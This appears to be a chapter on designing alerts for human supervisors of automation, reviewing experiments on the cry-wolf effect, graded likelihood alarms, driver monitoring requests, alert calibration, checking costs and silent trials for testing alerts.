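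Researchers in Berlin then tested likelihood alarms in the simulated chemical plant, where students decide whether to send containers for rework. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), describe an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey that compared two alarm systems with the same liberal first threshold. The binary system's alarms had a PPV of 0.43, and participants who could not check them before responding answered about 70%. The three-level system divided the same alerts into red alarms, with a PPV of 0.88, and warnings, with a PPV of 0.29. Participants who could not check these alerts answered 99% of the red alarms but only 31% of the warnings.

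Wiczorek and Manzey had argued that false warnings would harm a system's credibility less than false alarms, because a warning means only that there might be a fault. Participants reported more trust in the graded system. But they answered only 47% of its alerts overall, because the cry-wolf effect had moved from the alarms to the warnings, which were far more common.

Whether this helps depends on how many faults get only a warning. In this experiment, the system gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. Of these, 52 were warnings, which covered about half of the faults it detected. If participants responded equally often to true and false alerts of the same level, grading would have cut needless repairs from about 27 to 13 per 100 containers. It would not have helped them catch more faults, since they would have missed about 11 per 100 containers with three levels and about 10 with the binary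 alarm.

### More levels or a stricter alarm

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then tested whether a fourth level would help. They gave 44 students a binary, three-level or four-level alarm, all built on the same detector. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty and 68 set off some kind of alert. They told the students the true PPVs before the test, and the students could not check an alert before acting.

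| System | Level | Alerts | PPV | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red alarm | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels | Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow warning | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels | Red alarm | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber warning | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow warning | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students with four levels treated a yellow warning almost exactly like a green light. This was reasonable even though the message on the screen was that the molecular weight was "potentially too high", because only 18% of containers with a yellow warning were faulty, compared with 30% of all containers. In the three-level system, 29% of containers with a yellow warning were faulty, so students learned almost nothing from the warning beyond the overall fault rate. Designers can avoid this problem by comparing each level's PPV with the base rate before choosing its label.

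Wiczorek and colleagues noted that these students might have treated the four levels as two. They answered most red and amber alerts and ignored the rest, as they might have with a binary alarm whose threshold lay between yellow and amber. If so, the benefit came from a more conservative threshold, and the extra levels were unnecessary.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding a conservative binary alarm with a PPV of 0.69 to the comparison. They analysed data from 59 of the 60 students they recruited. All users of the conservative alarm had the same number of misses and the same number of needless repairs, which suggests that they responded to every alarm and trusted every green light. In the four-level group, 10 of 14 students ignored most of the lowest-level warnings, and half treated the higher-level warnings like alarms.

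Combining the published PPVs with the answers in the table above gives an estimate of how many errors each system would produce in 100 containers. With three levels, for example, students answered all 16 alarms, repairing about 14 faulty containers and two good ones. They also answered 12 warnings, repairing between three and four faulty containers and about eight and a half good ones. That leaves about 12 of the 30 faults unrepaired.

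| System | Faults missed | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal binary alarm | 14 | 22 |
| Three levels | 12 | 10 |
| Four levels | 10 | 9 |
| Conservative binary alarm, if students answer every alarm | 7 | 11 |

These are calculated values, not counts of what students did. They are based on the assumption that, at each alert level, students' answers were unrelated to whether the alerts were true. This is plausible because the students had no other information about the containers.

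The statistical tests support only part of this table. Wiczorek and colleagues found significantly fewer needless repairs with either graded system than with the binary alarm. Misses did not differ significantly between the three systems, so the fall from 14 to 10 could be due to chance. Zirk and colleagues found significantly fewer misses with the conservative binary alarm than with each of the other systems. Their three-level group tended to miss the most faults, but not significantly more than the liberal binary group. In the same study, the differences in needless repairs fell just short of statistical significance. The evidence that a conservative binary alarm reduces misses is therefore stronger than the evidence that grading does.

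People catch more faults with the conservative alarm, even though it gave no alert for about seven of the 30 faults and the liberal threshold missed only one. Students answered the conservative alarm every time, which more than made up for the faults it failed to detect. By the same arithmetic, the conservative alarm leads to fewer misses than the liberal binary alarm if people would answer less than about 80% of the liberal alarm's alerts, while three levels lead to fewer misses only if they would answer less than about 60%. Students answered 70% of binary alarms in the earlier experiment and 56% in the later one, so the calculated effect of three levels on misses is slightly harmful in the earlier experiment and slightly helpful in the later one.

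People may not typically answer every alarm when 31% of the alarms are false. In the first chemical-plant experiment by Manzey and colleagues, only six of the 11 students whose alarm had a PPV of 0.7 answered nearly every alarm. If students answered 90% of the conservative alarms, they would miss about nine faults, only slightly fewer than with four levels.

Rare errors are a more serious difficulty. In the chemical plant, a threshold with a PPV of 0.69 still detected over three-quarters of the faults, because nearly a third of containers were faulty. In the 10,000-decision example, only 0.5% of decisions are wrong, and an alert strict enough to reach the same PPV would detect about 22 of the 50 errors. The other 28 would matter more to a designer than they would under the experiment's scoring rule, which treats a miss and a needless repair as equally bad. Even in the chemical plant, if a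 miss were more than about five times as bad as a needless repair, people who answered every liberal alarm would do better than those with the conservative one, but participants did not answer every liberal alarm.

Zirk and colleagues suggest four levels as a compromise for designers who don't want to build an alarm that misses some faults by design. A four-level alarm gives some alert for nearly every fault, and students who used it did better overall than those who used the liberal binary alarm. But if people ignore yellow warnings, they will still miss the faults that trigger only a yellow warning.

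### Experiments in which grading did not help

The collision-alert experiments by Wickens and Colcombe also tested a three-level version. The 12 student pilots in each experiment got a full alert for a likely conflict and a milder one for aircraft expected to pass at three or four miles, near the boundary for a conflict. The extra level did not help overall. In the first experiment, pilots' tracking was about 7% worse with three levels than with two. In the second, they detected conflicts less accurately with three levels when tracking was difficult.

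This may be because grading hardly changed how often the top-level alerts were true. In the first experiment, 81% of the top-level alerts were true, compared with 78% of the alerts in the two-level version. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. Pilots therefore had to interpret an additional signal without getting a more credible top-level alert. In the chemical plant, by contrast, grading raised the PPV of the red alarm from 43% to 88%. The pilots also depended less on the alert because they could judge conflicts for themselves on a traffic display.

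Wickens and Colcombe's result is therefore weak evidence against likelihood alarms in general, but it does show that adding a level is not enough. The top level has to be considerably more accurate than the binary alarm it replaces, and people have to be able to recognise it while busy with something else. Visual versions of the three-level alert caused most of the difficulties in these experiments.

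There is also no good evidence that many levels work better than a few. Zirk and colleagues describe an experiment by Shurtleff (1991) in which people identified shapes as friends or foes with a binary alarm or one with four, six or eight levels. People did significantly better with four or eight levels than with the binary alarm, but no graded alarm was significantly better than another. In a visual-search experiment by St. John and Manes (2002), people did better with a six-level aid than with a binary one. The experiment did not include a simpler graded aid, so it could not show whether six levels were better than three.

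Each extra level also makes it harder to learn what the levels mean. If a supervisor gets 30 alerts a month and three of them are red, it will take ten months to see 30 red ones. Until then, the supervisor may rely mainly on the colour and wording, so these need to match the probability from the start.

### Requests to watch before requests to take over

In the chemical plant, people could respond to both warnings and alarms only by repairing a container or leaving it alone. A graded reliability alert can instead call for a small response at a low level and a larger one at a high level. The break-even PPV for responding to an alert depends on the burden of an unnecessary response, so an alert that only requires someone to look up can be worth answering even if it is usually needless.

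Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tried this in a driving simulator in Munich. The car drove itself while the driver played a game on a tablet. In one drive, the car gave a monitoring request 12 seconds before each of five pedestrian crossings. It said "Please monitor" to ask the driver to watch the road, and kept driving. At two of the crossings, pedestrians then stepped out from behind a bus stop or a parked truck, and the car gave a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them. In the other drive, the driver got only the takeover requests. Lu and colleagues analysed data from 38 drivers, who each did both drives.

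With monitoring requests, drivers were already looking at the road in 61 of 68 cases when the takeover request came, compared with 15 of 67 without them. They also braked 0.44 seconds sooner, which Lu and colleagues calculate would take about another 13 km/h off the car's speed during hard braking. At crossings without pedestrians, drivers braked needlessly only once in 114 cases. They reported a lower workload with the monitoring requests, and 31 of the 38 preferred the system that gave them.

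Some of this benefit probably came from the earlier notice, since drivers had 12 seconds to prepare instead of five. But the car could not have given a reliable takeover request that early, because the pedestrians were still hidden. If it had issued a takeover request at every crossing, three of the five would have been needless, and drivers would have had to put down the tablet and drive each time. A request to watch required little of drivers, so the car could issue it early on weak evidence.

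Lu and colleagues assumed that the car would use a map to find places where takeovers are common, so it did not need to detect its own uncertainty. A designer of other automation could use any condition known to raise the error rate in the same way, such as an unusual type of document or a poor-quality X-ray.

A second alert level also changes what people infer when the higher-level alert doesn't come. In a final drive, Lu and colleagues gave the drivers two monitoring requests at empty crossings, then a third at a crossing where pedestrians appeared but the car issued no takeover request. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three were looking at the road with their hands on the wheel, and they said afterwards that they had been expecting a takeover request. The other 35 braked an average of 2.4 seconds after the pedestrians appeared, compared with 1.8 seconds at the second takeover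 in the earlier drive.

Lu and colleagues had told drivers before the experiment that a takeover request would come only if the car detected the danger. But every earlier encounter with pedestrians had included a takeover request, so drivers had good reason to find its absence reassuring. The simulator may also have made it easier to wait, since nobody could get hurt. Still, a monitoring request is meant for situations in which the car may fail to recognise a danger. If drivers watch the road but wait for a stronger alert before acting, the request has only partly worked. Practice with a few cases in which the stronger alert never comes might help, though the study did not test this.

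### Whether drivers go on preparing

A monitoring request that usually leads to nothing could produce a cry-wolf effect. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance with Monitoring Requests, Biomechanical Readiness, and Take-Over Performance*, looked for this effect in video recordings of the same drivers. Every driver looked up after every monitoring request that the cameras captured, on average within 0.7 seconds. Drivers took longer to ready their hands and feet, and did not always do so.

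By the third request, the drivers' preparation appeared to depend on what had happened after the first two. All three drivers who had needed to take over both times moved their hands into a better position, compared with three of the six who had not needed to take over either time. All four drivers who had needed to take over both times prepared their feet, compared with none of the four who had not needed to. The numbers differ because some recordings were unusable. A few drivers kept playing for a moment after a request, or went back to the game before the car had passed the crossing.

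These groups are far too small to measure the effect, and no driver had more than two needless requests in a row. Zhang and colleagues also point out that drivers probably expected a takeover at some point, which may have kept them alert. But the pattern suggests that people may cut back on the more tiring parts of a response while still doing the easiest part. All the drivers looked up, so recording only that would have shown full compliance.

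The lost preparation could delay braking. At the second takeover, drivers with a foot over the brake pedal began to brake after 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.0 seconds for those whose feet were far from the pedals. Foot position may not have caused the difference, since more attentive drivers may both prepare better and react faster.

Lu and colleagues cite an experiment by Tijerina and colleagues (2017) with notices closer to a low-confidence alert, because the car told drivers when it was less sure of the lane markings. Frequent notices that required no response produced a cry-wolf effect. A lower alert level can therefore still cause alarm fatigue, even if it asks little of drivers. A car that gave a monitoring request at every city crossing might give dozens an hour, and drivers would rightly conclude that they could not use the tablet in town. Continuous displays of the car's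 confidence avoid these interruptions, but drivers may stop looking at them while doing something else.

Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, tested a similar alert in an online simulation with 60 participants. In some scenarios, an alert about the car's uncertainty came before the takeover request. Participants rated these scenarios higher for how much notice they got, how prepared they felt and how effective the alerts were. They also understood the reason for the takeover better. The alert only modestly reduced the difficulty of switching away from a distracting task.

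These ratings suggest that people would welcome preparatory alerts, but drivers who feel prepared may still brake too late. The three drivers who hit the pedestrians in Munich had fully complied with the monitoring request.

### Keeping the levels accurate

With graded alerts, supervisors answer nearly all top-level alerts but few bottom-level ones, so errors that the detector ranks too low are likely to go uncorrected. A liberal binary alarm gives the same alert whether the detector puts a wrong decision's error probability at 20% or 90%, as long as both are above the threshold. With a graded alarm, the same underestimate can move an error from a level that supervisors usually answer to one they usually ignore, so graded alarms need well-calibrated estimates.

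A detector's raw score may not measure how likely an alert is to be true. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that flags unusual medical decisions, such as not ordering a test that most similar patients had received. The program was built using the hospital records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients, and it gave more unusual decisions higher scores. Fifteen doctors assessed 222 of its alerts, with three doctors reviewing each one. Hauskrecht and colleagues counted an alert as true if at least two of the three found it useful.

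The share of true alerts rose from 25% for the lowest scores to 66% for the highest, so the score could support at least two levels. But the highest scores ranged from 0.8 to 1.0, so a designer who read them as probabilities would have told doctors that at least 80% of those alerts were true, when only 66% were. An unusual decision can be sound. In one case the program recommended that doctors continue a blood thinner after surgery, but the patient was bleeding and had gone back to the operating theatre. The program lacked this information, which was only in the written notes.

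The highest-scoring alerts also differed in accuracy by type. Of those about missing laboratory tests, 73% were true, compared with five of the ten about missing medication. Ten alerts are too few for a firm comparison, but a designer should check whether a "strong" label is accurate for every kind of alert that carries it. A randomly chosen true alert would have a higher score than a randomly chosen false one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

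Hauskrecht and colleagues also note that a standard method of turning a classifier's scores into probabilities can give miscalibrated results, so they estimated the probabilities directly from past cases. These probabilities describe how often doctors make a decision, not how often it is a mistake, so someone still has to judge a sample of alerts at each level to find out how accurate they are. The doctors in this study judged alerts from old records, away from the ward, so their judgements show how accurate the levels were but not how busy doctors would respond to them.

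Levels that are accurate at first can become misleading when conditions change, because they depend on the base rate. If the share of faulty containers in the chemical plant fell while the detector stayed the same, the four-level alarm would overstate the likelihood of a fault.

| Level | PPV when 30% are faulty | PPV when 10% are faulty | PPV when 3% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alarm | 88% | 64% | 34% |
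| Amber warning | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| Yellow warning | 18% | 5% | 1.5% |

At a fault rate of 3%, the red alarm is less reliable than the amber warning used to be. Supervisors who had learned to act on red without hesitation would make two needless repairs for every useful one, and might then start to doubt the only level they had always answered. A reliability alert's PPV falls like this when developers improve the machine without adjusting the alert. They can restore the red level's PPV by raising its threshold, but some errors that used to trigger a red alarm will then trigger an amber warning.

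An increase in faults is more dangerous and harder to notice. If half of the containers were faulty, a third of yellow warnings would be true, up from 18%. People who ignored them would miss ten faults per 100 containers at that level alone, instead of six. The number of yellow warnings would fall from 34 to 30, so nothing at that level would suggest that they had become more important. A supervisor or designer would have to notice the rise in red alarms, from 16 to about 25.

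The detector can also change. If an update makes an image-reading program more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones, some errors will trigger yellow alerts instead of red ones. The remaining red alerts may still be mostly correct, so supervisors who respond only to those would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Measuring a level's PPV precisely also takes more cases than a designer might expect. The red alarm in the chemical plant was right 14 times out of 16. If those 16 alarms were a sample from a working system, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV would run from about 62% to 98%. A graded alarm divides the alerts that a binary alarm would group together, and its top level usually has the fewest. A designer with little data can therefore justify two alert levels more easily than four.

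## Letting the supervisor check an alert before acting

The students who ignored nearly every alarm in the first chemical-plant experiment had no way to tell which alarms were true. Manzey and colleagues ran three more experiments in which students could look at the data behind an alarm before deciding how to respond. Very few students in these experiments ignored most of their alarms, even when nine in ten were false, until the experimenters gave them a third task.

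### An eight-second check

In the second experiment, 80 students again ordered chemicals while sending containers for rework or letting them pass. This time they could also open a menu, pick the container and, after two seconds, see a heat image that always showed whether the product was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

At a PPV of 0.1, none of the 16 students who could check alarms ignored nearly all of them, whereas seven of the 12 who could not check had done so. Checking was the most common response at every PPV up to 0.7, but at 0.9 students more often reworked the container straight away.

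Students made the right decision after 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, compared with 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. Decisions were best at the lowest PPV because students checked those alarms most carefully. But ignoring every alarm at that PPV would have been right 90% of the time. If the two wrong decisions in every 100 were both ignored true alarms, students missed a fifth of the true alarms. At a PPV of 0.9, obeying every alarm would have been right 90% of the time. Students were right only 87% of the time, so they must have left some true alarms unanswered.

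In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, although both errors lost them the same number of points. The researchers had expected people to check most at a PPV of 0.5, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and less towards either extreme. The students may have felt that a faulty product would do more harm in a real plant. The cancer story in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment similarly led students to recheck more. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that a mistake made by following an alarm may seem more excusable than one made by ignoring it.

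### When a check is worth the time

Students completed less of their other work because of this caution. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or below, they completed about 61 chemical orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call this over-checking, but whether the students checked too much depends on how much other work a check displaces and what it can prevent.

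Let *K* be the cost of a check that always reveals the truth, *M* the cost of ignoring a true alert and *N* the cost of acting on a false one. If *p* is the probability that the alert is true, checking is the cheapest option when

*K* / *M* < *p* < 1 − *K* / *N*

Below this range it is better to ignore the alert, and above it to act without checking. In the experiment, *M* and *N* were both four points, the difference between gaining two and losing two. The 14 lost orders were worth 21 points, so *K* was roughly half a point per alarm, which makes checking worthwhile at PPVs between about 0.11 and 0.89. If each check had taken a full eight seconds away from ordering at the first experiment's pace, *K* would be about 1.15 points and the range would narrow to 0.29 to 0.71. These estimates are rough because they compare different groups of students. By either estimate, checking lost points at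 a PPV of 0.1 and gained them at 0.5.

Checking would have been sensible even at a PPV of 0.1 if misses had been more serious. If the penalty for passing a faulty container had been ten times as large, the lower limit for checking would have dropped to a PPV of 0.03 or less. Most reliability alerts with a low PPV exist because a miss could be very serious, so a manager who sees supervisors checking many false alerts should not assume that they are wasting time.

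Students also checked some containers that had a green light. They almost never did so when 98% of green lights were correct, but they checked about 40% of them when 93% were correct. The group that checked more had more missed faults, about four per 100 containers instead of one, but slightly fewer false alarms, so false alarms do not explain the increase. With 7% of green lights wrong, 21 checks would find only one or two faults, so a few misses can create a lot of extra work.

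### Longer checks and busier people

In the third experiment, students had to check pressure as well as temperature, which took about 14 seconds. The 60 students checked somewhat less than those in the second experiment, but the pattern across PPVs was much the same. Only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. The longer check reduced checking of green lights more clearly than checking of alarms.

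In the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had to exchange coolant between tanks by opening and closing valves in a fixed order, which took at least 40 seconds each time. At a PPV of 0.1, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. Checking remained the most common response at 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.7 students mostly reworked containers without checking. They also checked only about 9% of green lights when 93% were correct, down from 40%.

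A supervisor who can check an alert first decides whether to look at the evidence, then decides how to respond. Good evidence improves only the second decision. A busy supervisor may decide whether to look based on the alert's track record alone, which brings back the cry-wolf effect. A designer who adds a check therefore has to make sure that supervisors have time to use it, including on busy days.

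Shortening the check saves time even if it does not change how often people look. Checking all 543 alerts in the 10,000-decision example would take about 127 minutes at 14 seconds each and 72 minutes at eight. Students spent part of those eight seconds opening a menu, choosing a container and waiting for the image. Displaying the evidence in the alert itself would save most of that time.

### Graded alerts and checking together

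Graded alerts could save time by showing people which alerts to check. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded and binary alarms with and without a way to check them. Being able to check improved students' decisions about alerts with both systems. It also made them do worse at their other task, but only with the binary alarm. Graded alerts with checking gave the best overall results.

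One likely reason is that students could act on red alarms immediately and check only the warnings. With the three-level system described earlier, someone who did this would make 52 checks per 100 containers instead of 68, but would also make about two needless repairs.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that graded alarms no longer had any benefit over binary ones when checks took longer. Changing the proportions of the different alert types did not affect performance. Slower checks should increase the benefit of graded alarms, since each check avoided saves more time, but perhaps people with binary alarms also check less when checks are slow, and so lose less time on their other work. Whatever the reason, a designer with a slow check should not count on graded alerts to make up for it.

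### What the alert should show

A supervisor can check an alert quickly if it identifies the point in doubt and shows evidence that could settle it. A "low confidence" alert on an X-ray does neither, so the radiologist has to search the whole image. The table below gives suggestions for what to show in four kinds of reliability alert.

| Alert | Point in doubt | Evidence to show |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor disagreement | Which airspeed is right | Both readings and one from a separate instrument |
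| Low-confidence X-ray result | Whether a faint line is a fracture | The original image, the area in question and the program's second most likely answer |
| Driverless car's question | Which lane is open | Live video, the possible paths and the time left to answer |
| AI agent's request | Whether to delete a folder | The files that would go and whether a backup exists |

Showing the supervisor alternative answers can speed up a check, because it is often easier to choose between two answers than to judge whether one is right. The alternatives can also mislead if neither is right, so the supervisor needs the raw input too. The chemical-plant experiments used only one kind of evidence at a time, so they cannot show which kind works best.

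How much detail an alert needs depends on what the supervisor already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers on four simulated drones and click any that became critical. Each scene lasted 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. A briefing beforehand had covered either 75% or 30% of these problems. For about half the participants, a voice assistant named each problem in full ("drone 3, battery low") in the order they arose, until its speaking time ran out. For the rest, the assistant shortened an alert to "battery low" if the briefing had already led the participant to expect trouble with that drone's battery, and used the time saved to announce other problems.

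After the less complete briefing, participants with the adaptive assistant caught 86.0% of problems, compared with 74.5% for the others. After the fuller briefing, the difference was three percentage points and could have been due to chance. Shortened alerts averaged 1.7 seconds and full ones 2.8 seconds. Once the voice had stopped, participants took longer to work out a shortened alert than a full one, but they still clicked a correct number half a second sooner, counting from the start of the alert.

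Participants found a matching problem after 95% of shortened alerts and 98% of full ones. This comparison overstates how well the shortened alerts worked, because a click on any critical battery counted as understanding "battery low". When an alert could refer to two problems, participants caught both only 70% of the time. If a supervisor has to find one particular fault, the alert should name it.

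The higher detection rate does not show that shorter wording is better, either. The adaptive assistant also selected which problems to mention, and it announced 94% of those the briefing had left out, compared with 38% for the other assistant. An assistant that used full wording but gave priority to unexpected problems might have done equally well. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of wording from the effects of selection and timing. Their assistant also had exact information about what the briefing had covered, and all its alerts were true. A real system has to estimate what the supervisor knows, and a supervisor used to false alerts may not bother to work out what an incomplete one means.

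A pilot who is already comparing two airspeed readings may need only a few words, but a remote agent who was just helping another car needs the full message. On a screen, the designer can serve both by putting the point in doubt on one line and the evidence below it.

People who used the adaptive assistant did not have a more accurate overall picture of the scene afterwards. One participant said they forgot each alert as the next came up. A supervisor who has to hand over to a colleague therefore also needs a written record of the alerts.

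### Showing how confident the machine is

A confidence score shows how likely the machine is to be right, but the supervisor also needs to know how high the score must be before they can safely leave the machine alone. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated three displays for computer-security alerts. The first showed only the classifier's verdict, and simulated analysts escalated anything with a score of at least 0.5. The second showed the raw score, and analysts escalated at 0.7. The third showed a calibrated probability with a recommendation to escalate at about 9%, the cost-based threshold described earlier.

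| Display, with the better of the two classifiers | Missed attacks | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw score | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated probability and recommendation | 77 | 18,007 |

Chowdhury and Tanvir chose the analysts' thresholds themselves and have only planned a study with people, so these figures show the effects of following different thresholds but not whether a display would make anyone follow them. Attacks were also unusually common in the test data. There were at least 32,490, so at least 64% of the cases escalated under the third rule were real attacks, a far larger share than analysts could expect in a working security centre.

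The third display also labelled a case as highly uncertain if its probability of being an attack was between 45% and 55%. But the recommendation to escalate depended on whether the probability was above 9%, so a case at 10% would be labelled "low uncertainty" even though a tiny change could reverse the recommendation. The display had a safety rule to escalate highly uncertain cases that fell below the 9% threshold, but the rule never applied because every highly uncertain case had a probability of at least 45%. A more useful label would show how close a case is to the escalation threshold.

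### When the supervisor cannot judge better than the machine

The heat image in the chemical plant was always accurate, and Manzey and colleagues say it is unknown how accurate a check must be to produce the same behaviour. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous X-ray may be as unsure as the software. If most alerts are false, even a fairly accurate check can do more harm than good.

Suppose a supervisor recognises 80% of the machine's errors but also overrules 10% of its sound decisions. The two thresholds in the 10,000-decision example then give the following results.

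| | Liberal threshold | Conservative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts checked | 543 | 56 |
| Errors corrected | 36 | 22 |
| Sound decisions spoiled | 50 | 3 |
| Net change in correct decisions | −14 | +19 |

With the liberal threshold, the supervisor makes the decisions worse overall, even when checking every alert conscientiously. To break even, they would have to overrule no more than about 7% of the sound decisions. The same supervisor clearly improves the decisions with the conservative threshold. The comparison changes if overruling a sound decision does less harm than leaving an error uncorrected, for example because it only leads to another test.

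Before sending an alert to a person, a designer should find out how often people are right on the cases that trigger it. Their accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor substitute, because the flagged ones are likely to be harder. If people do no better than the machine, the alert should prompt a request for new information, such as another X-ray view, or go to someone with more expertise. If neither is available, a person's approval would only make the decision look checked, so the machine could instead take the safest reversible action or keep its answer and mark it as uncertain.

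### Deadlines, shared faults and queues

Students in the chemical plant had five seconds to start a check, and the container then waited until they had finished, but a car keeps approaching a pedestrian while the driver checks an alert. Supervisors need time to notice the alert, check it and act. In the Munich driving simulator, the takeover request came only five seconds before a collision, so an eight-second check would be useless there. The designer has to have the car warn the driver earlier, as the monitoring requests did, or slow down by itself during the check.

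When people cannot check an alarm and missing a real problem would be far worse than a false alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm. Airline crews already follow such a rule for warnings of a collision with another aircraft. Manzey and colleagues would go further and automate the response if more than half of the alarms are true, since people obey most of these alarms anyway. Automation is sensible only if the automatic response is fairly harmless. Even stopping a driverless car, which seems safe, can cause problems. In the San Francisco power cut, cars that stopped to wait for an answer blocked traffic.

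A check can also share the fault it is supposed to reveal. When false satellite signals give an aircraft the wrong position, a crew may compare a terrain warning with a moving map that uses the same position, so the two will agree even though both are wrong. Likewise, an AI agent that has misunderstood a task may give a convincing explanation of a harmful command, because the explanation rests on the same misunderstanding. An independent check needs another source, such as the aircraft's radio altimeter or the actual list of files the command would delete.

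Shared faults also distort what supervisors learn about the alert. Suppose that half of the 45 true alerts in the 10,000-decision example come from a fault that also affects the supervisor's evidence. Those decisions will look sound, so the supervisor will mistake the correct alerts for false alarms and trust the alert less. They will find only about 22 errors and conclude that 4% of alerts are true, when the real figure is 8%.

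Even when each check is quick and reliable, alerts can arrive faster than supervisors can check them. The two operators at the Milford Haven refinery received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. If they had done nothing else, together they could have checked about 165 at eight seconds each, or about 94 at 14 seconds each. Evidence also goes out of date while an alert waits, so a remote agent who opens a five-minute-old request needs to see the road as it is now. Graded alert levels can help supervisors decide which alerts to check first. When many alerts have one cause, the supervisor can check that cause once for the whole group, as long as they can still see the alerts that do not fit.

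## Testing the alert and keeping it believable in use

A designer can test an alert before anyone sees it. In a silent trial, the detector runs on live cases and records when it would have sounded, while supervisors carry on with the checks they already make. If the alert turns out to be poor, nobody has learned to distrust it. Supervisors also can't respond to it, so their responses don't hide what the machine would have done. (They may still step in on their own initiative.)

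### Labelling alerts and silent cases

Reviewers then judge whether the machine was wrong in each of a sample of recorded cases. The sample must include cases with alerts, to estimate the PPV, and cases without alerts, to estimate misses. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases triggered an alert, because that knowledge may make them look harder for a mistake.

Suppose a designer wants to release an alert if its PPV is about 0.5 but not if it is about 0.3. A simple rule is to pass the alert if at least 40% of the labelled alerts are true.

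| Alerts labelled | True alerts needed to pass | Chance of passing an alert with a PPV of 0.3 | Chance of failing an alert with a PPV of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 23% | 13% |
| 50 | 20 | 8% | 6% |
| 100 | 40 | 2% | 2% |

Twenty labels are too few, but 50 are enough for most purposes, although the estimate of positive predictive value (PPV) will still be rough. If 20 of 50 alerts are true, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from about 28% to 54%. Comparing two versions of an alert requires more labels because both PPVs are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between PPVs of 30% and 50% at the 5% significance level, reviewers would need to label about 93 alerts from each version.

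These calculations work only if the alerts are independent. If one dirty camera caused 30 of the 50 alerts, the sample contains much less information than 50 independent alerts would. The designer should therefore spread the sample over different days and conditions. Ndichu and colleagues also recommend testing filters for security alerts on data collected later than the data used to build them, and reporting how performance declines over time.

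Misses are much harder to estimate. In the 10,000-decision example, 9,457 decisions trigger no alert, and only five of those are wrong. A random sample of 200 would contain no errors about 90% of the time. When a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the 95% upper limit for the error rate is about 3/*n*, which is 1.5% here. At that limit, there would be about 140 missed errors, three times as many as the alert catches. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to label 3,000 decisions without alerts and find no errors, but they would probably find one or two.

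Reviewers can save time by concentrating on cases that nearly triggered the alert. Under the normal model used earlier, the roughly 1,100 silent decisions closest to the threshold contain nearly four of the five misses. But a real detector may give some errors very low scores because the machine had high confidence in them, so reviewers also need a random sample of the other silent cases.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they mistook 1% of the correct decisions without alerts for errors, a full review would produce about 95 false misses along with the five real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss.

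### Testing with enough alerts for people to learn

Because a silent trial can't show how people will respond, the designer needs a test in which participants have other work to do and receive enough alerts to form an opinion of them.

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost. Some participants received 45 recommendations to salt, 29 of them false, and others received 56, 38 of them false. The second group trusted the forecasts less and was less likely to follow the advice, although the effect was moderate. The share of false recommendations rose only from 64% to 68%, so participants may have reacted more to the number of false alarms than to the share. A study with five or six recommendations per person would have had little chance of finding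 this effect.

Suppose a designer wants to know whether people answer 90% of true alerts early in a test but only 75% later on. An 80% chance of detecting that drop requires about 100 true alerts in each period. Twenty participants would be enough to supply them if each received ten true alerts over the whole test, but at a PPV of 8%, each would also receive 115 false ones. The test would need more than 20 people, because one person's responses tend to resemble each other. Making more of the alerts true would shorten the test, but it would also remove the high share of false alerts that causes the drop the designer is looking for.

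The pace of alerts also matters. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, had people look for target alarms that made up 2%, 6% or 10% of a stream, with information arriving every one, four or eight seconds. The pace affected how well they detected the targets, but the share of targets did not. Participants only had to spot the targets, not decide whether to believe them, so this result doesn't contradict the cry-wolf effect. Because pace affected detection, a test at an average pace may miss problems that occur when many alerts arrive together.

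### What to measure in use

After release, the log can show how many alerts each supervisor gets, how many they answer and how quickly, and how often they silence or disable the alert. Reviewers still need to label a sample of alerts regularly to estimate the PPV, separately for each level if the alert has several.

A high dismissal rate does not by itself show how many true alerts a supervisor missed. Suppose a supervisor dismisses 500 of the 543 alerts in the 10,000-decision example, or 92%. Since 498 of the alerts are false, this supervisor may have answered 43 of the 45 true ones and missed two. Another supervisor who answered 43 alerts at random would have the same dismissal rate but would miss about 41 true alerts. Probability matching would also produce a 92% dismissal rate, and Bliss and colleagues found that most people match.

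Reviewers can tell these two supervisors apart by labelling 100 of the alerts that each one dismissed. The first supervisor's sample would probably contain no true alerts, while the second's would contain about eight.

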